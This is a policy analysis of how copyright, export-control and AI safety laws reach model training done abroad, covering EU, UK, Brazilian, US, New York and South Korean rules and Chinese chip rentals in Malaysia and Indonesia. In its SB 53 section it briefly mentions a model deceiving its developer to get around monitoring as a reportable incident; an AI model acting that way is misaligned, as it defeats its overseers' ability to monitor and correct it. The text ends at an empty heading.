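The European Parliament said in its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, that EU copyright law should apply to any generative model on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it. Under this proposal, models whose developers had not observed copyright would be barred from sale. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

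The members' reasoning is not entirely consistent. In one paragraph they present the rule as an interpretation of existing law, but in another they say that the principle of territoriality "must be adapted" to achieve it. That adaptation would be unnecessary if existing law already covered foreign training.

The resolution also calls for a presumption against developers that have not been fully open about their training data. A court would presume that such a developer had used the claimant's work unless the developer proved otherwise. Under the Parliament's two proposals together, a claimant in Getty's position would not have to prove where the training took place, and might not have to prove that its pictures were used.

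The resolution has no legal force, because the Parliament can only ask the Commission to introduce EU legislation. The Commission welcomed the resolution in its reply but did not respond to the call to bar models. It is preparing a review of the 2019 copyright directive and will consider whether copyright law needs further changes.

Britain came closer to a binding rule. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted 145 to 126 for amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill from Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer. One of them would have made the government require operators of web crawlers and general-purpose models with links to the UK to comply with UK copyright law, wherever the copying took place. This would have been far stricter than the EU's rule, under which developers need licences only for works whose owners have opted out. UK law has no exception for commercial text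 and data mining, so developers would have needed licences for almost all the protected work they trained on.

The House of Commons removed the amendment. The Lords then voted several times for narrower versions that would have made AI companies disclose the works they had used, but gave way in June 2025. The Act that passed contains neither rule, but it led to the government's March 2026 report on copyright and AI.

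Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, covers anyone who develops an AI system for the Brazilian market. In the late-2024 draft that Rättzén analyses, research bodies, libraries, museums and a few other kinds of organisation could mine works for non-commercial purposes. Commercial developers would have to pay copyright owners, who could also refuse to let their works be used. The draft left unclear whether developers would owe payment for copying done outside Brazil. Rättzén thinks the bill would do little about offshore training if they would not. Brazil's Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

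### Why patent law can stop these imports

Patent law faced the same problem decades ago. Suppose a company holds a German patent on a cheaper way of making a well-known drug. A competitor uses the process in a country where it isn't patented and ships the pills to Germany. The competitor could once sell them there freely, because the patent covered only use of the process, and nobody had used it in Germany.

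Many countries have since closed this gap by letting the patent owner stop imports of a product made by the patented process. When Congress was considering the change in 1986, a House of Representatives report said there was "no policy justification for encouraging such overseas production". Under Article 5*quater* of the Paris Convention, the main patent treaty, if a country protects products made at home by a patented process, the patent owner has the same rights over imported ones.

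The Berne Convention has no equivalent rule for products made by copying. It provides for the seizure of imported copies, even when they come from a country where the work is not protected, but this does not apply to a model that contains no copies.

Rättzén explains the difference partly by what governments agree on. They generally accept that using a patented process without permission is wrong wherever the patent is in force, but they disagree about whether copying for data analysis is wrong at all. The number of owners also matters. A company can search a register for the patents on a process before it starts, but copyright arises automatically, and a single language model may draw on the works of millions of people, any of whom could try to stop the import.

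Even the patent rule might not cover a trained model. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), Housey had patented a method for finding out whether a substance might work as a drug, and it accused Bayer of using the method abroad and bringing the results into the United States. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, held that the import rule covers manufactured physical goods and not information. A file of weights looks more like Bayer's research results than like a manufactured physical good.

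Rättzén proposes a new right modelled on the patent rule. Anyone who placed an AI model on the home market would be liable if its development had involved the automated use of protected works without permission, wherever that use took place. Each country could add its own exceptions. The proposal is attractive because the regulated act, placing the model on the market, happens at home. Rättzén is unsure whether the current copyright treaties allow this, but he may be too cautious, because the Berne Convention lets countries give authors more protection than it requires.

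### Foreign sovereignty

Critics of market-access conditions say that Europe should not decide what a company may copy in Japan. Rättzén argues that a country has a strong interest in regulating training on its own territory, and that copying outside Europe has no real link to Europe. In his view, applying European copyright rules to that copying may also breach the Berne Convention, under which each country's law "exclusively" governs protection within its borders. A government could reply that it is regulating AI products, not copyright, but Rättzén finds this distinction artificial when the AI rule borrows its standards from copyright law.

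In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the cosmetics ban could cover products whose ingredients had been tested on animals outside the EU to satisfy another country's rules, if the company relied on the results to show that the product was safe to sell in Europe. The company could still test on animals abroad and sell elsewhere. In the same way, Japan can go on permitting the copying, and a developer can train there and sell to the rest of the world. The sovereignty objection has more force against the Parliament's resolution and the Kidron amendment, which would apply domestic copyright law to copying abroad.

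### Conflicting duties

A developer normally trains a large model once and sells it in many countries. Rättzén warns that if each country applied its own copyright rules to that training, the developer would face conflicting laws.

Most of these differences are not true conflicts. Singapore permits a company to copy the news archive but does not require it to, so a company that leaves the archive out complies with both Singaporean and EU law. The laws would conflict if one country required copying that another forbade, and none of the laws discussed here does that.

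However, a developer might have to follow several countries' rules in the same training run, honouring opt-outs for Europe, paying copyright owners for Brazil and, under something like the Kidron amendment, buying licences for Britain. The strictest country with a market worth having would in effect choose the training data for everyone. Customers in Japan might then get a less capable model because of a rule their own parliament had decided against.

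### Trade law

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow countries to regulate imports but restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers. In the 1980s the United States blocked imports of a synthetic fibre that the Dutch company Akzo had made in the Netherlands, because the American company DuPont held a US patent on the process. The European Community complained, and in 1989 a panel under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO ruled against the United States, mainly because imported goods faced a harsher procedure than American goods accused of the same infringement. The panel did not rule out blocking imports because of how they were made.

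The AI Act should do better on this test because it gives a developer in Paris the same copyright duties as one in San Francisco. The United States could still argue that the burden falls mostly on American companies. Goods and services also come under different agreements, and it is unsettled which of the two a model is.

If the EU lost a discrimination claim, it could invoke an exception for measures needed to enforce a country's laws, including copyright law. But if Quintais is right that training in Singapore breaks no EU copyright law, the EU would have nothing to enforce.

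A WTO case might never produce a binding ruling, because the organisation's appeal body has not functioned since 2019 and a government that loses can usually block the ruling by appealing. Political retaliation is a more immediate risk. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A year later the US Justice Department told a New York court that AI training is fair use and a matter of national security, according to *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026). An administration that takes this view is unlikely to accept a European ban on an American model over what its developer copied in the United States.

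### Developers who stay away

A market-access condition works only if developers want access to the market. In Rättzén's worst case, developers abandon some countries because complying costs more than the sales are worth, leaving people there without the best models.

Companies have already withheld AI products from Europe. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could process images. Meta had announced a similar policy the year before and blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, though its main dispute at the time was over privacy rules on training with users' posts. The threat to withhold products is therefore credible, but Meta's decisions don't show that a copyright opt-out would be enough to drive a company away. Most of the large American developers signed the Code and kept selling in Europe.

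If a developer left the EU market, European authors would gain little, because the model would still have learned from their work and would compete with them everywhere else. Whether a developer would leave depends heavily on the size of the market a government can threaten to close. The EU has about 450 million people. Britain has less than a sixth as many, and the Kidron amendment would have required far more of developers than the AI Act does.

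## Have developers moved training to escape rules?

Chinese companies have trained models abroad because American export controls kept the best chips out of China. No developer is publicly known to have moved a training run to escape copyright law.

Much of what people say about copyright and relocation is prediction or lobbying. A company may warn that strict rules would drive it abroad, or an economist may find more AI companies in countries with looser rules, but neither is an example of a developer moving a training run.

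### What Japan and Singapore hoped to gain

Japan and Singapore both hoped that permitting data analysis would help their AI industries. Seth Hays, writing for the think tank CEPA, quotes a Japanese government report that linked the reform to industry's hopes for new products based on analysing large volumes of information. In Singapore's parliament, minister Edwin Tong connected the 2021 exception to "efforts to grow our Artificial Intelligence and technology sectors".

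A government can want a bigger AI industry without trying to attract training runs from other countries, and neither quotation mentions foreign developers. Both governments have also encouraged licensing since then. Hays reports that technology companies wanted Singapore to allow wider access to works behind technical barriers, and that the government refused and urged them to make deals with publishers. Singapore would probably have been more accommodating if it had mainly wanted to attract training.

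### Warnings that developers would leave

OpenAI's warning to the US patent office that copyright barriers could drive innovation to a "foreign jurisdiction" is weaker in context than when quoted alone. OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence* answered a request from October 2019, when the company was still writing about GPT-2. OpenAI was quoting an article by the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel while arguing that training is fair use. The quoted words are a prediction about the technology in general, and OpenAI didn't say that it would train abroad. It asked for an authoritative ruling in its favour because legal uncertainty was costing developers money.

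By March 2025 OpenAI was making a different argument. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025), a blog post, quotes OpenAI calling fair use for AI "a matter of national security" and pointing to the progress of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI's concern here was that Chinese competitors could overtake American ones that have to stay within copyright law. This argument does not involve OpenAI relocating.

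Companies also withdraw such threats. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then being drafted. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The threat was about selling in Europe, not training there, but it shows that a warning made while a law is being debated may be weak evidence of what a company will do.

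In *Can the UK Become Competitive on Text-and-Data Mining for AI?*, a paper for a British think tank that promotes entrepreneurship, Howes (2024) wrote that continued uncertainty was likely to encourage AI companies to relocate. He named no company that had done so.

Howes does describe events that could have tested the prediction. In 2022 the British government announced a copyright exception for data mining that would have covered commercial use and allowed no opt-outs. This would have made the UK about as permissive as Singapore. The government abandoned the plan in early 2023 after rights holders complained. If copyright mattered a great deal to where developers train, some might have announced British training projects in 2022 and cancelled them a year later. Howes reports no such projects. The test is weak, since the government never changed the law and a few months is a short time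 to plan a data centre.

Rättzén wrote in 2024 that he had not yet seen anyone relocate to escape rules on training, but he thought it might be only a matter of time. Two years later, there still appears to be no documented case. Stability AI comes closest, but nothing in the Getty litigation showed that it had trained in the United States to avoid British copyright law.

This silence is not strong evidence that no company has moved its training. A company that moved to avoid paying authors would have no reason to announce it, and outsiders would have as much trouble finding out as Getty did. Smaller developers in particular could rent servers in another country without anyone noticing. The largest training runs are harder to hide because they need buildings full of chips, which researchers count.

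### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth.

Epoch AI's separate data on clusters, which are large groups of connected chips, show a similar pattern. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the clusters' computing performance and China had 15%. Japan, long a leader in supercomputing, played only a marginal role more than six years after its copyright exception took effect.

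These figures are rough. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little information is public. The figures also measure chips rather than training, and a country's share of the chips may differ from its share of the big training runs, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers. Even so, the errors would have to be enormous to hide a move of large-scale training to Japan or Singapore.

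Power, chips, capital and speed explain the location of training better than copyright law does. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), if recent growth continues, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need nine gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Few places can supply that much power to one customer.

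Few companies can afford to build a large computing cluster. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips will usually have to train its models where one of these companies has built a cluster.

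Delay also puts a developer at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a developer waited seven months for a site in a country with more permissive copyright law, the capacity of its rivals' largest site could double in the meantime.

Copyright liability is small next to these sums. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, though enormous for a copyright case, is about 0.2% of that $670 billion. A large developer could save more from cheaper electricity than from a more permissive copyright law.

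Singapore and Malaysia are neighbours with different copyright rules. Singapore has one of the world's clearest copyright exceptions for AI training, but it is short of land and power, and it paused approvals of new data centres between 2019 and 2022. Malaysia has no such exception, but it has room to build. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, said that Malaysia had been on track to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026. Many of those data centres will be running finished models or doing ordinary cloud computing, so this doesn't prove that developers chose Malaysia for training. But Singapore's permissive copyright law did not outweigh its shortage of land and power.

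The United States is harder to interpret. Its copyright law is unsettled, but developers there have a serious fair use defence, which may have made some feel safe enough to stay. If American law had forbidden training from the start, large clusters might be distributed differently. The figures therefore show that permission alone does not attract large clusters, but copyright may still influence where developers train.

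### Do permissive laws attract AI work?

Oxford Economics, a consultancy, compared copyright law and AI performance in Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Douzenis summarises the work in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*. The researchers judged how clear and flexible each country's rules on training were, then compared this with its research and development, digital infrastructure, readiness of the wider AI industry, and adoption. Countries with clearer and more flexible rules tended to do better, particularly in research and development. The researchers rated Singapore's rules the most flexible and Australia's the least.

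Seven countries are too few to isolate the effect of one law. Singapore is rich, well educated and good at attracting investment, and it would probably outperform Thailand in AI research regardless of its copyright law. A strong technology industry could also be the cause of a copyright exception rather than the result, since it means more companies lobbying for one. Douzenis concedes that success does not depend on copyright alone and that favourable copyright rules have not made up for Japan's weaknesses elsewhere. His article does not name a funder, which would be useful to know because technology companies pay for much of the research in this debate.

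According to other research that the study cites, countries with more permissive copyright laws produced 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures per month than restrictive ones. But a country could gain patents and ventures without hosting any more training runs, because a patent records where somebody sought protection for an invention, and a new venture may never train a large model or may rent American servers to do it.

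There is better evidence that copyright affects academic research. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé found that data mining made up a smaller share of academic publications in countries where researchers needed the copyright owner's consent. This suggests that restrictive laws may discourage some work altogether, which would harm a country's research without anyone moving abroad. One would expect this effect at a university with a small budget and a cautious legal department, but it may not apply to a commercial developer with billions of dollars and its own lawyers.

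The studies make it plausible that permissive rules help a country's AI industry a little, but they don't show where developers train their models.

### What American law stopped Chinese companies from doing

American export controls have had a more visible effect. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. For the next four years, the law left Chinese companies largely free to rent the same chips in other countries.

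| From | What changed | Could a Chinese company rent restricted chips abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China | Yes |
| November 2023 | They also need one to supply Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries | Yes, from an owner that isn't Chinese |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing, which the government never enforces | Yes |
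| May 2025 | Suppliers may need a licence if they know the chips will train models for certain military uses | Usually |
| January 2026 | BIS considers licences for some chip sales to China case by case | Usually |
| November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies | Only up to a threshold, unless the supplier has a licence |

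The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the 2022 controls. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, even for a data centre elsewhere, according to the Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could still pay to use chips owned by a Malaysian company.

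The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, of some advanced models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

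On the day of that announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also issued a warning about renting out advanced chips. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it said that access to these chips for training AI models could assist military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, a supplier might need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud company if the supplier had "knowledge" that the cloud company would train models for a Chinese customer and that the models were for one of those uses. The warning did not cover renting chips to train an ordinary commercial chatbot.

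Meanwhile, Washington relaxed its policy on selling some chips directly to China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the rule BIS issued a month later could permit exports of up to a million chips. The rule did not extend to more powerful chips, so Chinese developers who wanted Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still had a reason to look abroad.

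### Training in Malaysia and Indonesia

In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, the Wall Street Journal reported that June. Their employer, a Chinese company, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China. If the servers held the usual eight chips each, the company was renting about 2,400 chips.

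The same newspaper described a case in Indonesia that November. The telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 server racks with 72 Blackwell chips each, about 2,300 in total, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was to use them in a Jakarta data centre. Under the rules then in force, Indosat could buy the chips because it is not a Chinese company, and INF Tech could use them because it was renting rather than buying them.

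Larger companies were doing it too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in South-east Asian data centres. According to its sources, such training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The timing is good evidence that the companies trained abroad because of the chip restrictions. Nobody has produced similar evidence that developers moved training to escape copyright rules.

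Some other cases remain allegations. For example, a White House official has claimed that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of AI processors and similar chips between January and April 2025, 32% more than in all of 2024, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. American cloud companies were also building there, and analysts could not tell from the trade figures how much of the capacity was for Chinese customers.

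Developers could also get around the controls without moving training abroad, by using chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a unit that measures chips against Nvidia's H100. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch reached these figures by separately estimating how many chips had left legitimate supply chains and how many smugglers had resold in China, two numbers that should roughly agree.

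Epoch also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

The rentals of known size involved a few thousand chips each, far fewer than Epoch thinks were smuggled. Alibaba and ByteDance may have used many more, but no one has published a reliable total for Chinese training abroad. The evidence shows that Chinese developers train abroad and why, but not what share of their training happens there.

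### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A BIS rule against these rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The rule does not forbid a Chinese company to log in to a server. It applies anywhere in the world, and it also covers owners who bought chips for another purpose and later put them to this use.

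The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips with the same score to train V3, released in December 2024. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than today's largest, and both the Malaysian and Indonesian arrangements would probably exceed the limit. BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing customers between them.

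Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia, but the separate limit on serving Chinese customers applies to them.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence. It is too early to know whether their customers will return to data centres in China, turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, or find suppliers willing to break the rule. Moving from Malaysia to another country won't let them avoid the rule, because it depends on the chip and on where the customer has its headquarters.

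The rule also makes claims about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. BIS may disagree with some companies that thought they were using a lawful gap.

Congress has moved more slowly on the same problem. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported in mid-November that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access but still needed the Senate's approval. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, quoted in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), complained that China was "simply renting what they can't buy".

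### Why chips moved training and copyright has not

The chip controls took away American chips that Chinese developers could not easily replace. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A company that wanted to train a competitive model still needed American chips, and renting them in Kuala Lumpur was worth the trouble of carrying hard drives there by plane.

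Copyright law rarely forces a developer to move training. A developer can buy licences, leave out works whose owners object, or train first and defend itself in court. Anthropic and Meta both trained on books without permission and were sued after the models were built. Export controls take effect before training, because a company cannot train on chips that the supplier never ships. This difference in timing probably matters more than how strict each rule looks on paper.

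The availability of chips, rather than copyright law, seems to have determined where Chinese companies went. Oxford Economics found the copyright rules on training to be uncertain or restrictive in Malaysia and Thailand, yet Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysia, and a White House official says that one did so in Thailand. Perhaps these companies thought no copyright owner would find out or sue, but in that case too, the text of the local law had little influence on them.

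There is more evidence of Chinese companies renting chips abroad than of developers moving training to avoid copyright law, partly because people have looked much harder for the rentals. American officials, journalists and researchers have spent years tracing Nvidia's chips, which leave customs and corporate purchase records. A British start-up that rents a server in Singapore to avoid licensing photographs leaves almost no trace, and officials in Washington have no interest in it.

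A larger reason is that copyright law has so far given the biggest developers little cause to move. Most are American and already train in a country where fair use has often protected them. The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS did not remove that protection, because the case did not involve generative AI. The developers' decision to stay is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they lost it.

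A Supreme Court ruling that training a chatbot on unlicensed books infringes copyright would better test whether developers will move, because they might then have as much to gain from moving as Chinese companies had from renting in Malaysia. They would still need a country with a permissive law and enough power and chips. Japan has had such a law since 2019 but has so far built few of the necessary clusters.

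## Which safety rules apply during training, and which wait until release?

Most safety rules for advanced AI take effect when a developer releases a model. Of the laws now in force, only California's clearly imposes duties on a company that is still training a model or never plans to release it, but it lets the company decide how to train.

Timing matters more for safety rules than for copyright. A novelist can still sue over her book after a model is released, but a duty that begins at release cannot prevent the theft of an unreleased model or a loss of control over it inside the company.

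To compare the laws, suppose an American company with revenue of several billion dollars a year rents a data centre in Malaysia and trains a general-purpose model there with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It never lets outsiders use the model, but its engineers in San Francisco log in every day to write code and do research. Assume Malaysia imposes no safety duties of its own.

| Law | Compute threshold | When duties can begin | Link to the territory | Maximum penalty |
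|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will pass the threshold | Placing the model on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | When training starts | None stated | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Before development in New York | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
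| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Unclear before the model is offered to others | Effects on the Korean market or users | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

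Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. Recital 112 explains that developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. The Commission's 2025 guidelines call for developers to estimate the amount before the main training run starts. A notification can therefore fall due during training. This is the closest the Act comes to a training-stage rule, but the developer only has to report that such a model is coming and does not need permission to continue.

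Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the model's development
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Signatories write a safety framework, decide which risks they will not accept, assess the model at chosen points during development, and send the AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. The guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run. Some of this work should therefore happen during training if the model will be released in Europe, wherever the data centre is.

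The Act is not entirely consistent on this point. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before then. Yet the notification can fall due at that stage. The most sensible reading is that a developer planning to sell in Europe has to notify early and do its safety work during development, but that the AI Office would have little basis for punishing poor testing of a model that the developer then abandoned.

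The company in the example has no obligations to the EU, not even the duty to notify. The Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not for payment. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

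Companies could argue at length about what "essential" means. The internal model would be part of the service if it secretly answered the hardest questions from the company's European customers. It is much less clear whether the model would count as essential if it only helped engineers write the software behind that service.

The company might also use its internal model to generate training data for a smaller model, and sell the smaller one in Europe. Recital 111 counts the computing used to generate that data towards the smaller model's total, but does not mention the computing used to train the larger model, which could be far more. A developer could therefore avoid disclosing its most capable model to the AI Office while selling Europeans a model trained on its output.

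### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, comes closest of these laws to regulating development. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations, or who intends to use that many. The company in the example became a frontier developer when it started the run in Malaysia. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the threshold matches the one in a since-rescinded 2023 federal order.

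The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, and other major changes, so a company gains nothing by splitting the training between two countries.

Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it, covering matters such as the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model internally
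- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger
- give the employees responsible for such risks an anonymous way to raise concerns.

All of these apply to the company in the example. It avoids only the duty to publish a transparency report on the model, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party.

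The statute does not mention where training takes place. It requires the company to publish and report information, and any failure to do so would occur at its office in San Francisco. The company would therefore have a weak argument that the law does not cover the run in Malaysia, even though courts usually presume that a California law does not govern conduct outside the state.

A company might have a better chance of avoiding the law if a subsidiary, say in Malaysia, trained the model and the parent's engineers only used it. The subsidiary would be a large frontier developer because the law counts the whole group's revenue, but California would have trouble enforcing the law against it. The parent would be covered only if it had itself "initiated the training". A court could well decide that a parent that planned, paid for and directed the run had done so, but the statute does not specify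 this.

The law is much weaker on what developers must do during training. It requires the framework to describe how the company sets its own danger thresholds, tests for them and decides whether to use a model extensively in-house, but it does not set a test that a model must pass or require anyone to stop a run. This fits Wang and colleagues' prediction that rules aimed at general-purpose models will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

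The duty to comply with the framework gives the law some force. If the company has promised to pause training when a model shows signs that it could help make a biological weapon, then continuing to train it in Malaysia would break Californian law. But the company writes the promise itself, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less. The fine for breaking the promise is at most $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large.

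Theft of a model's weights also counts as a critical safety incident, which the company must report, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone copied the weights from the Malaysian data centre, the company would not have to report the theft on that ground until somebody had been hurt. Loss of control over a model counts only under the same condition. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

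California nearly adopted a stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to take precautions before training began, such as securing the model against theft, preparing to shut it down completely and writing a safety protocol. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would at first have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, and models fine-tuned from these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. California chose disclosure instead with SB 53, which the law firm ZwillGen notes leaves out the pre-training safety requirements.

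### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

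The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute threshold and revenue test as SB 53, and nearly the same duties on frameworks and internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

New York also requires a filing before development. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state doesn't assess the model or the training plan, so the requirement is not a licence to train. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small amount for a developer of this size.

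Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act covers a model only if it is at least partly developed, deployed or operated in New York. It therefore does not cover the company's Malaysian model as long as only people in San Francisco work on it or use it. If engineers in Manhattan helped train the model, it would be partly developed in New York. If they only logged in to use it, coverage would be less certain, because the Act does not define "operating" and the chips would still be in Malaysia.

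This makes New York's law easier to avoid by moving, although its wording on development is stricter. A company with staff in both states could keep its New York office from working on the model, but it would still have to meet all of SB 53's requirements in California.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing than a level set by decree. The decree sets that level at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people. Businesses must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a covered system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

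The phrase "throughout an AI system's life" could include training. But the Act regulates AI businesses, and it defines a developer as someone who develops AI and provides it. Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A company that trained a model in Malaysia and sold it in Seoul would therefore be covered, but if it used the model only in San Francisco, no Korean user or sale would connect it to the Act.

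Article 36, the most distinctive provision for foreign developers, requires a company without an office in South Korea to appoint a local representative if it is large enough, for instance if it has at least a million daily users there. The representative deals with the ministry for the company, including on the safety reports, and the company is responsible if the representative breaks the law. This gives the regulator someone in South Korea to ask about training done abroad. However, the duty applies only to companies that do business in South Korea, and the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

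### Washington

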